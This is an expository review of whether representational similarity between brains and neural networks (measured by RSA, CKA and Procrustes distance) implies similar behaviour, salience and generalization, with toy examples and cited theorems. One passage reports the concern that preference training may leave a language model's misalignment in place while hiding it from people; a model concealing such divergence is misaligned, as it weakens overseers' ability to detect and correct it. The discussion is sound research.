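# Does representational alignment imply aligned behaviour, salience and generalization?

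## The inference from similar representations to similar behaviour

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' internal representations of the same items agree. The systems may be people, monkeys, single brain regions or artificial neural networks. A representation is the internal state, usually a list of numbers, that a system forms in response to an input. Examples are the firing rates of a few hundred neurons while a monkey looks at a cup, or the activations in one layer of a network that has received a photograph of the cup.

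Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers measure representational alignment, and many hope to learn something about behaviour from it. Two systems are behaviourally aligned to the extent that they produce the same outputs, including the same errors, on the same inputs. Inferring behavioural alignment from representational alignment takes several steps, some much weaker than others. Since a system acts on its representations, it seems natural to expect that two systems with matching representations will act alike, treat the same things as important and extend what they have learned to new cases in the same way.

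The question matters in practice for AI safety. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes AI alignment research as divided between behavioural approaches, which examine a model's inputs and outputs, and representational approaches, which examine its internal activations. This division would matter little if either kind of alignment guaranteed the other.

### Comparing two layouts

Comparing two systems number by number rarely works. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that a neuron-to-neuron correspondence cannot exist even within one species, because individual brains have different numbers of neurons. Researchers instead calculate how far apart each system places every pair of items, then check whether the two sets of distances agree. A system's pattern of distances is called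 its representational geometry.

Take an invented case with four items: a cherry, a melon, a teaspoon and a ladle. Four systems represent them with two numbers each, one for kind (food or utensil) and one for size (small or large). In system A a difference of kind is worth 12 units and a difference of size 5, so the cherry sits at (0, 0), the melon at (0, 5), the teaspoon at (12, 0) and the ladle at (12, 5). System B uses 4 and 3. System C reverses A's values, with 5 for kind and 12 for size. System D gives kind 12 units and registers nothing about size. These are the straight-line distances:

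| Pair of items | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry–melon | 5 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| teaspoon–ladle | 5 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| cherry–teaspoon | 12 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| melon–ladle | 12 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| cherry–ladle | 13 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| melon–teaspoon | 13 | 5 | 13 | 12 |

Such a table, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain, captures which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates one system's column with another's:

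$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\left(\{d^{X}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{d^{Y}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

$d^{X}_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in system $X$. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the four items in the table give six. The distance may be straight-line distance or $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two items' response patterns. The outer correlation may be a Pearson correlation or a rank correlation, which depends only on how each system orders the pairs by distance.

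Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from inner products instead of distances. (To get the inner product of two items, multiply their lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.) Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},\qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

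$K$ is one system's table of inner products and $L$ is the other's. The matrix $H=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ subtracts averages, so the result doesn't depend on where each system places its origin. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, amounts to multiplying the two centred tables entry by entry and summing the products. CKA's denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

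With straight-line distances, neither RSA nor CKA changes if one rotates a whole layout or enlarges it evenly. Procrustes distance, another common measure, allows for rotation too: it is the mismatch that remains after one has turned one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible. The four kitchen systems get these scores against A:

| Agreement with A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
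| RSA, rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation | 0.92 | −0.29 | 0.99 |
| CKA | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

A, B and C hold the same information. A readout, the part of a system that turns a representation into an output, could recover both kind and size from any of the three, and would only have to rescale the numbers. Two representations are functionally similar when a suitable readout can compute the same things from both. D is not functionally similar to the others, because it puts the cherry and the melon in the same place. Yet D is the closest match to A on two of the three scores, while C is the worst match on all three, even though it holds the same information as A.

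*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented case in which one system devotes 99% of its neurons to one signal and 1% to another, and a second system does the reverse. RSA makes the two look very dissimilar, although they represent the same information, while a regression from one to the other makes them look identical. Because the case is invented, it proves only that such a disagreement can happen. It arises because straight-line distances depend mostly on the directions in which the representations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues consider this a merit of CKA, since those directions are consistent across networks with different random starting points and useful across tasks. It helps in finding what dominates a representation, but is a drawback for anyone who wants to know everything the representation contains.

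The choice of measure matters on real networks as well. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt) reports that common measures often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in random initialization learn similar representations.

### A common framework, and the monkey and human example

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and more than thirty co-authors from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning try to give their fields a shared vocabulary. They find five components in most studies of representational alignment. The first two are the data, which are a set of items, and the systems that respond to them. Measurements are the readings researchers take from the systems, since they often can't observe the full internal state. Embeddings are the representations researchers reconstruct from those readings, and an alignment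 function turns two sets of embeddings into a single score.

One of their worked examples is the study by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The data were 92 pictures of isolated objects, and the systems were two macaques and four people. The measurements were electrode recordings from 674 single cells in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region late in visual processing, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of the same region in the people, at 316 small volumes of tissue. The embedding was a table of distances, $1-r$ for each of the 4,186 pairs of pictures. The alignment function was the correlation between the monkey and human tables, which was 0.49. In both species, animate objects were separated from inanimate ones, and faces and bodies formed separate clusters.

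The match varied by category. The correlation was 0.66 among pictures of humans and 0.20 among inanimate objects. Among human faces alone there was no match (−0.05), though with only 12 faces the test had little power. The overall correlation of 0.49 doesn't reflect these differences, and it would have misled anyone using it to predict how a monkey tells one person from another.

The study also did not measure behaviour towards the objects. The monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point, and the people watched for colour changes in a small cross. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) measured such behaviour in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*. Sixteen people dragged the pictures around a screen so that similar objects lay close together. Their judgements correlated with the geometry of human inferior temporal cortex at 0.39, a better match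 than with any other brain region or computer model in the comparison. But the human region resembled the monkey region more than it resembled the human judgements. People separated humans from other animals, and man-made things from natural ones, more sharply than the cortical geometry did. Mur and colleagues suggest that other brain systems add these divisions. If so, one region can have similar geometry in two species while people's judgements also depend on other systems.

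Measuring alignment, as these two studies do, is one of the framework's three aims. Another is bridging, which brings two systems' representations into a shared space so that researchers can pool them or translate between them. The third is increasing alignment, which involves changing at least one system to make it more like the other.

The fields pursue these aims differently. Neuroscientists compare species, individuals and computer models of the brain, and they rotate different people's scans into a common space before averaging them. Machine-learning researchers compare networks with one another, partly to see whether models converge, and train small "student" networks to match a large "teacher". Cognitive scientists mostly infer representations from behaviour, such as similarity judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages, in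 which number and kinship terms aligned well and words for natural kinds and common actions aligned much less. When researchers reconstruct a representation from behaviour, the method itself produces some agreement between the two, so that agreement cannot count as evidence that one predicts the other.

### The steps of the inference

Written out, the inference from an alignment score to similar conduct runs like this:

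1. On a sample of items, the two systems have similar geometry.
2. So similar information is available in both.
3. So both use similar information.
4. So both give that information similar weight.
5. So both treat new cases in similar ways.

An alignment score gives direct evidence only about geometry, and even that evidence can mislead if the sample is poorly chosen. In natural photographs, shape and texture are correlated, since things shaped like cats tend to have fur. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that this correlation may hide differences in how much people and image-recognition networks rely on each. In the kitchen example, if the sample had contained only cherries and ladles, kind and size would have coincided perfectly, and a system that registered only kind would have been indistinguishable from one that registered only size. fMRI and scalp recordings can also distort or enhance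 features relative to what is available to the brain itself.

System D shows how inferring shared information from similar geometry can fail. A signal that accounts for little of the total variation can be missing entirely while barely lowering the score. System C shows the opposite error, where two systems hold the same information but score poorly. A good score is still some evidence that two systems share information about whatever dominates the geometry, and that inference would have been right for A and D, which both register kind.

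Now suppose two systems both have exactly A's representations, but one sorts the items into two boxes by kind and the other by size. The first puts foods in the left box and utensils in the right, and the second puts small things in the left and large things in the right. They agree about the cherry and the ladle but disagree about the melon and the teaspoon, so they treat half the items differently despite perfect alignment on every measure. The distances between representations cannot reveal this difference because it lies in the readout. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026), which finds structural similarity among representations that models learned from text, images and action, similarly cautions about its own results that geometric measures capture relational structure and do not directly assess functional equivalence. Two systems may also have similar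 representations early in processing and diverge later.

Salience is how much weight a system gives a feature when it judges, selects or acts. Two systems can use the same features and still weigh them differently. For example, a robot making coffee and the person who wants it might both consider the cup's angle and its distance from the edge of the table, but trade them off in different proportions. These weights can't be reliably inferred from the geometry of a representation. Even if A's representation gives 12 units to kind and 5 to size, kind may not matter more to A. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that a system may represent two signals equally well and use them equally often, yet one may produce much smaller changes in the representation, perhaps only because of how learning went. They also observe that most similarity measures treat larger differences as more important, which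 builds in something like the assumption that geometry reflects salience.

Generalization, the way a system extends what it has learned to cases unlike those it learned from, is the hardest thing to infer from similar representations. A table of distances among 92 pictures contains no information about a ninety-third. Inferring generalization requires assuming that whatever produced the match on the sample will also produce it elsewhere, but in some cases patterns are known to change with the data. Individual neurons in the language model BERT appear to encode song titles when examined on one set of texts and dates of historical events on another. Brain responses to a single item also change with attention, repetition and context. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend using diverse items, including controlled ones that separate correlated features, and testing on categories that the original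 comparison left out. This would make the inference to generalization safer, but it would not fix the problems with the earlier steps.

### What the framework's authors conclude about behaviour

Muttenthaler and colleagues treat behaviour as the result of a representation and a mapping from that representation to an output. If two systems behave differently, their representations, their mappings, or both differ. If their mappings are the same, perfect representational alignment implies perfect behavioural alignment.

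This is correct, but "perfect" has to mean more than a perfect score. If we swap the order of system A's two numbers so that size comes first, every distance stays the same, and RSA and CKA both remain at 1. But a readout that uses the first number would then sort by size instead of kind. The guarantee requires either representations that match number for number or a mapping that depends only on the distances.

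Some tasks do have a mapping of the second sort. In an odd-one-out task, a person or model sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. If the choice depends only on the distances, A and B must agree, because they rank the distances in the same order. Given the cherry, the melon and the teaspoon, both pick the teaspoon, while C picks the melon. D also picks the teaspoon and agrees with A on every other trio, but because D doesn't represent size, it can't identify the small food when asked. Two systems can therefore be behaviourally aligned on one task and not on another, so any claim that similar representations lead to similar behaviour needs to specify which behaviour.

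Matching outputs also don't require matching representations. Quicksort and bubblesort order a list by different procedures and return the same result. Similarly, Kornblith and colleagues point out that one can stretch a neural network layer's representations unevenly, apply the inverse change to the weights applied to them, and leave the output unchanged. The stretching can change the CKA score a great deal, as C's stretching did.

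*On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) turns this into a rule for when to stop aligning. It argues that a difference between two agents' representations matters only if it changes something relevant to their interaction, and that when resolving differences takes resources, the agents may have no reason to resolve those that don't matter. The paper allows that a distinction with no use in one interaction may still belong to an agent's wider knowledge. This is a problem for generalization, because the next task may require that distinction.

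Under the framework, representational alignment is neither a prerequisite for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them, but the two are related. The representations a system starts with constrain what it will learn to output, and what it learns to output shapes its representations in turn. On this view, representational alignment is therefore one possible tool for aligning outputs, and a way of finding out why two systems' outputs differ. This argument gives reason to expect that aligned representations and aligned outputs will often occur together, but how often, and for which systems and tasks, is an empirical question.

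### Disagreement with and without misalignment

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, make a similar distinction for agents who hold beliefs. They use "divergence" for a difference in judgement, measured as the gap between the probabilities that two agents assign to the same claim, and "misalignment" for a difference in how the agents represent what they are judging.

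Similar representations and similar behaviour can each occur without the other. Early geocentric and heliocentric astronomers had very different pictures of the heavens but made much the same predictions about where the planets would appear. Conversely, two people may judge the similarities among vaccines, medicines and poisons in the same way, and so could have a perfect RSA score, even though only one of them thinks vaccines are safe. Private experience can also differ despite a perfect score. Oktar and colleagues count two people's representations as aligned if both find red closer to purple than to green, even if one person's red is the other's green.

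The distinction affects how agents respond to new evidence. When two people who disagree share a representation, it is fair to expect that seeing the same data will bring them closer together, but this may not happen with misaligned agents. For example, observers noticed that the stars look the same size all year, and geocentrists and heliocentrists both reasonably took this as confirmation of their own view. Geocentrists reasoned that an Earth at the centre is always equally far from the stars. Heliocentrists held that the stars were so distant that the Earth's orbit would make no visible difference.

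Oktar and colleagues apply the distinction between divergence and misalignment to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards answers that human raters prefer. In their terms, this reduces divergence but may leave misalignment in place. They worry that a model trained this way might represent things very differently from people without showing it, because training has removed the disagreements that would have exposed the difference. They want models to remain able to express disagreement so that people can detect misalignment, but they leave open how to train for that while keeping the models usable.

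## What mathematical results guarantee

Some links between representation and behaviour have been proved, and each proof covers every network that meets its assumptions. The assumption about the readout needs particular attention because several theorems concern the best readout a representation permits, which may differ from the one a system actually uses.

### CKA as average agreement between readouts

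The formula for CKA contains no task and no output. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, nevertheless gave it an exact meaning in terms of tasks. Take a system that responds to $M$ items, and write its responses as a matrix $X$ with a row for each item and a column for each neuron, shifted so that every column averages zero. A target $z$ is a list of $M$ numbers, one per item, that a readout should reproduce, such as 1 for every food and −1 for every utensil. The readout is linear: it multiplies each neuron's response by a weight and adds up the results. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights $w$ that maximise

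$$\frac{1}{M}z^{\top}Xw-\frac{1}{2}w^{\top}G(X)\,w$$

The first term rewards an output that matches the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on $G$. If $G(X)=\lambda I$, the second term penalizes only large weights. The best weights are then $w^*=X^{\top}z/(M\lambda)$, and the readout's output is $Xw^*=K_Xz$, where $K_X=XX^{\top}/(M\lambda)$ is the system's rescaled table of inner products.

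A second system $Y$ has its own best weights $v^*$ for the same target, and the inner product of the two outputs, $z^{\top}K_XK_Yz$, measures how well the two readouts agree. The last step is to average over targets. If the items' target values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no pattern of values counts for more than any other, and the average agreement is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $K_XK_Y$. Dividing by each system's agreement with itself gives linear CKA exactly:

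$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*,Xw^*\rangle\;\mathbb{E}\,\langle Yv^*,Yv^*\rangle}}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\|K_X\|_F\,\|K_Y\|_F}$$

A high CKA score therefore means that the best linear readouts from the two systems give similar outputs on average, with all targets weighted equally. Most of those targets are arbitrary labellings of the items that nobody would want to compute. Inserting a third matrix, $K_z=\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]$, into the trace can give particular tasks more weight.

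Even when all targets are weighted equally, signals with large variance dominate the average. A readout needs large weights to reproduce a signal that barely changes the neurons' responses, and because large weights are penalised, the best readout gives only a faint output for that signal. Signals with large variance produce strong outputs. Harvey and colleagues show that a different penalty removes this effect. If $G(X)$ is the covariance of the responses, the penalty falls on the size of the output instead of the weights, and the same calculation gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Stretching a representation doesn't change this score.

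An average can also hide bad cases. Among targets of length 1, the best and worst agreement between the two readouts are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X\right)$$

The smallest eigenvalue, which gives the worst-case agreement, can never be above zero, even for a system compared with itself. This is because the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero, so a target with the same value for every item always gives an agreement of zero. The worst case is more informative when restricted to targets that at least one of the systems can decode.

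### Eight items and three features

A small invented case shows how much the average can hide. Let eight items combine three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of which is +1 or −1, in every possible way. System X stores the two numbers $(a,\ 0.3b)$ and system Y stores $(a,\ 0.3c)$. The three features are uncorrelated across the eight items, so the only overlap between the two tables of inner products comes from $a$:

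$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{1+0.3^4}\approx 0.992$$

RSA gives nearly the same result. A difference in $a$ adds 4 to the squared distance between two items in both systems, while a difference in $b$ adds 0.36 in X only and a difference in $c$ adds 0.36 in Y only. Over the 28 pairs of items, the Pearson correlation between the squared distances in X and Y is about 0.990.

Now suppose that X acts on $b$ and Y acts on $c$. They do the same thing only when $b$ and $c$ match, which is on four of the eight items, no better than chance. Shrinking 0.3 to 0.1 raises CKA to 0.9999 but leaves the agreement at half.

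For target $a$, both systems' best readouts reproduce the feature. For target $b$, X's best readout gives a perfect copy at 9% of the strength it achieves for $a$, while Y's gives zero for every item. The agreement for $b$ is therefore zero, but this barely affects the average because X's output for $b$ is so weak. The CCA score, which ignores signal strength, is 0.5 because each system stores two features and they share only one.

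Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee, though in one direction only. Harvey and colleagues show this by rescaling the two representations. When the diagonals of $K_X$ and $K_Y$ each sum to 1, their result is

$$\frac{P^4}{R}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\|Xw^*-Yv^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{4P^2-P^4}{R}$$

$P$ is the Procrustes distance, which ranges from 0 to $\sqrt{2}$, and the middle term is the average squared gap between the two readouts' outputs. $R$ is the participation ratio of $K_X-K_Y$, which equals $(\sum|\mu_i|)^2/\sum\mu_i^2$, where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of that difference. It is roughly the number of directions the difference is spread over, and is at least 2 here. If the Procrustes distance is small, the right-hand side is small, so the average gap must be small too. The converse can fail when $R$ is large, because small differences in many directions can add up to a large Procrustes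 distance while barely changing the average gap.

Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter measure, and it captures more of the difference between X and Y. Their distance is 0.41, or 29% of the maximum, while their CKA is within 1% of perfect. But even a small distance doesn't guarantee that the feature that matters is preserved. Replacing 0.3 with 0.1 reduces the distance to 0.14, yet the two systems disagree as often as before. The bound limits the absolute difference between outputs, so a signal that is faint in one system can be missing from the other without creating a large gap. If a later stage of processing amplifies the signal, it also amplifies the gap.

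All of this assumes that the two readouts have the same target. If both systems store $(a,\ 0.3b)$, CKA is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. But if one acts on $a$ and the other on $b$, they agree on only half the items, like the two kitchen systems, one sorting by kind and the other by size. If one acts on $a$ and the other on $-a$, they agree on none.

### Usable information and ideal readouts

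There is nonetheless a theorem that representational similarity is enough for functional similarity. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove it from definitions stated in terms of information. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two representations of an input $S$, and let $T$ be a task, meaning the correct answer for each input. The representations are functionally similar for $T$ if neither adds anything about $T$ once the other is known:

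$$I(Z_1;T\mid Z_2)=I(Z_2;T\mid Z_1)=0$$

They are representationally similar if the same holds with the input $S$ itself in place of $T$. The theorem follows because two representations with exactly the same information about the input have the same information about anything the input determines, including the answer to every deterministic task. The converse is false, because two representations may both keep what one task requires but discard different details of everything else.

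These definitions allow for a reader with unlimited powers. System X contains enough information to tell whether $a$ and $b$ match, but no linear readout can extract it, because across the eight items the product $ab$ is uncorrelated with both $a$ and $b$. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restrict the reader to a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear ones, and define the usable information about $T$ in $Z$ as

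$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid Z)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid Z)$ is the lowest average prediction loss any predictor in the family can achieve given $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest with no input. X contains zero bits of usable information about the product $ab$ for linear predictors and one bit for unrestricted predictors.

The theorem still holds under this restriction if the family is closed under composition, meaning that a permitted map followed by a permitted readout is also a permitted readout. If a permitted map reconstructs $Z_2$ from $Z_1$ without loss, any permitted readout that solves a task from $Z_2$ can also solve it from $Z_1$ when the map is applied first. Similarity therefore depends on which maps are permitted. The kitchen systems A and C, which stretch kind and size differently, are equivalent if the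 family allows each number to be rescaled, but not if it allows only rotations of the whole layout.

In the theorem, "similar" means perfectly equivalent. For practical use, Almudévar and Ortega replace this condition with a score. They measure the fraction of variance in each representation that a permitted map can reconstruct from the other, and take the lower of the two fractions. For systems X and Y and linear maps, the score is $1/1.09$, or 0.92, and with 0.1 in place of 0.3 it is 0.99. The theorem gives no guarantee in either case about a task that depends on $b$.

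Results on trained networks are more encouraging. Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. They counted two layers as functionally similar if a fitted map from one network's representation let the other network's later layers keep more than 95% of their usual accuracy. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability of functional similarity. Functional similarity was also common at low reconstruction scores, as the one-way theorem would suggest. The tests used the classification tasks that the networks had learned, and training tends to make the information for those tasks prominent, so a faint unshared signal like $b$ would have had little chance to lower accuracy. All the comparisons were between networks of the same broad type, and none involved transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

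CKA and RSA are connected to the theorem only through their correlation with the reconstruction score, which was strong among fully connected networks ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91). Almudévar and Ortega call them empirical proxies, so the theorem does not cover a high CKA score as such. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gets an approximate guarantee in another way, using stitched networks, in which a fitted map joins one network's early layers to another's later ones. It bounds the stitched network's error in terms of how misaligned the two representations are.

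Both kinds of guarantee concern what a suitable readout or map could achieve, and Almudévar and Ortega state explicitly that two systems' actual predictions may differ. For example, two systems that both store $(a,\ 0.3b)$ are functionally similar in this sense for every task, even when one acts on $a$ and the other on $b$.

### Four kinds of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, conclude that networks can have similar representations without similar function, and vice versa. By function they mean the mapping from input to output that a network actually carries out. Their conclusion seems to contradict the earlier result only because the two define function differently.

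Their main results concern the simplest network with a hidden layer, $\hat{y}=W_2W_1s$. The weights $W_1$ turn an input $s$ into a hidden representation $W_1s$, which the weights $W_2$ map to the output. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, can change the hidden geometry but not the function, as in the stretching that Kornblith and colleagues describe. Changing only $W_2$ can give a different function with the same hidden representations.

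Almudévar and Ortega would classify both cases differently. They permit linear maps between representations, so they would treat the stretched and unstretched hidden layers as equivalent. They would also call two networks with the same hidden layer and different $W_2$ functionally similar, because an ideal readout could compute either function from either network. Neither paper's theorem is in doubt, but Braun and colleagues' definition is the relevant one for predicting what two systems will do. Under that definition, the inference from representation to behaviour is not guaranteed in general.

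Braun and colleagues then look for conditions under which geometry does reveal something about the task. A vast number of weight settings fit this kind of network's training data equally well, and the paper groups them by what else they minimise. In the table, $S$ holds the training inputs, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries.

| Type of solution | Quantity minimised | Hidden geometry | Noise it withstands best |
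|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | none beyond training error | almost arbitrary | none in particular |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | almost arbitrary | noise in the inputs |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1S\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | unique | noise in the weights |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | unique | noise in the inputs, and in the weights too if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance |

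Hidden representations can be almost arbitrary even when a network's weights are optimal. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose optimal weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and they did much the same with a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. In the minimum representation-norm solution to the hierarchy task, by contrast, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the representations reflect both the hierarchy and similarities among the inputs. Comparing a network of one type with a network of the other therefore gives an imperfect RSA score, even when both compute the same function.

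In simulations, Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among equally good solutions and compared their hidden layers as they drifted. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever the comparison involved a general or least-squares solution, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. How well a regression could predict one hidden layer from another depended mainly on the types of solution. Networks that computed the same function scored only slightly higher on average.

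Noise in the inputs doesn't narrow the choice of geometry. If every input arrives with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected training error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|^2+\text{constant}$$

Only the product $W_2W_1$ appears, which is the function itself. The noise passes through the whole network, and it makes no difference how the work is divided between the two sets of weights. Noise in the weights behaves differently. An error in $W_2$ multiplies the hidden activity, so large activity makes it worse, and an error in $W_1$ reaches the output through $W_2$, so large readout weights make it worse. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error becomes

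$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(\|W_1S\|^2+\|W_2\|^2+\text{constant}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. This is the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, so robustness to noise in the weights selects a single geometry.

The eight items illustrate the effect of this selection. Suppose system X receives the three features as inputs and outputs $b$. If it stores $(a,\ 0.3b)$, the sum $\|W_1S\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$ is 19.8, because $a$ adds activity that the output doesn't use and the faint $b$ needs a readout weight of $1/0.3$. A network that stores only $b$, at the strength that minimizes the sum, computes the same function with a sum of 5.7. Y, whose output is $c$, will likewise store only $c$ when the sum is minimized. CKA between the two systems then falls from 0.992 to 0, a much better description of two systems that act on unrelated features.

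Requiring good generalization doesn't constrain the hidden geometry in the same way. Braun and colleagues identify the weights that fit the training data perfectly and also minimise error on a second set of examples. These weights still allow almost any hidden geometry. In these networks, the response to new input directions depends on how $W_2W_1$ acts on them, and the hidden representations of the training items give no information about performance on the second set.

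### Width and silent neurons

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend this analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They study weight changes that leave the output unchanged for every input, and prove that all the changes they consider affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features.

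A network can gain a feature without changing its output if the new neuron has an outgoing weight of zero. The neuron still contributes to every distance and inner product in the hidden layer. For example, if a network stores and outputs $a$, adding such a neuron that computes $10b$ leaves the output unchanged, but CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 0.01. Features can also be rescaled in networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the output.

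For ReLU and related units, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of similarity scores possible for networks computing the same function grows with width, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. When the inputs have at least about as many dimensions as there are items, as photographs usually do, this range extends from arbitrarily close to −1 to arbitrarily close to 1, whatever geometry the network is compared with. With $P$ items, $P(P-1)/2-1$ hidden neurons beyond the minimum are always enough to reach the limit. For the 92 pictures in the comparison of monkeys and people, that is 4,185 extra neurons. A network of that width could match the monkeys' geometry almost perfectly or reverse it without changing its outputs.

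These results concern which networks exist, and training may never produce the extreme ones. Theiss and colleagues also show that, among networks with the same function, those with the smallest total squared weights have no silent features. Under some further conditions, these networks all share one geometry, which stays the same as width increases. In that geometry, each feature's weight depends on how much it contributes to the function. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent, the usual training method, appears to favour solutions like these. They describe this as a bias of the learning process, and conclude that nobody should assume functional and representational alignment coincide without a specific justification.

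### From shared outputs back to shared representations

Many researchers also hope for the converse, that networks which do the same thing well end up representing things alike. An exact version of this holds for language models and most classifiers, in which the probability of an output $y$ given an input $x$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)^{\top}g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for the output. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to everything, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map takes one model's representations to the other's. This map may stretch the space, so even exact agreement in probabilities does not determine the CKA between the two models.

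Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that the result does not hold when two models' outputs differ slightly. They measure this difference by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure that gives most weight to outputs with high probability. They place one model's output vectors at fixed angles, then build a second model by permuting those vectors and moving the input representations with them. Each input's representation is still closest to the correct output vector, but the wrong output vectors near it are different. As the output vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the right answer and the KL divergence tends to zero, while the two sets of representations stay fixed and no linear map connects them. Two classifiers can therefore both have almost no training error and still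 have very different representations.

The information about the geometry of a model's representations is in the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers. Two models can both give "cat" nearly all the probability for a picture, while one rates "dog" far more likely than "truck" and the other does the reverse. This difference barely affects the KL divergence when the probabilities of "dog" and "truck" are both tiny. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and prove that models close by this measure have similar representations, up to a linear map.

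Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins developed informally, in 2024, the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so the more alike any two solutions must be. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make this idea precise for layered networks in *Contravariance Theory*.

Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one's values into the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual units match, up to rescaling. Each ReLU unit produces a kink in the layer's output where its input crosses zero. An affine map can't create or remove kinks, so two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU step must have their kinks in the same places, which means that their units match. The argument works only for units whose kinks occur within the data and affect the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi call these used units, and they measure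 a task's hardness by $m$, the smallest number of used units that a network of the given design needs in that layer to reach a given level of error. In a layer with $d$ units, at least a fraction $m/d$ must match. If the task requires 600 used units in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% of the layer's units have counterparts in the other network.

A second theorem removes the need to assume alignment at every layer. If two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer compared, and every earlier layer is minimal (roughly, no unit is redundant), then strong alignment spreads backwards one layer at a time. This fails only in a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains will probably inevitably converge when they are minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They extend the argument to transformers, where they expect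 units to match inside the attention and feedforward components but not in the residual stream, the running sum passed from layer to layer.

This is the best theoretical case for expecting alignment, but it depends largely on whether real networks are minimal. Theiss and colleagues reply that if networks grow along with the difficulty of their tasks, as they arguably do in practice, the set of solutions need not shrink. Yamins and Nayebi answer that a network can have many redundant weights and still use most of the units in each layer. They point out that larger language models keep making better predictions, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. Neither side has measured the fraction of units that a real task requires. Yamins and Nayebi list as open empirical questions whether networks are minimal and whether training steers them towards the exceptional cases.

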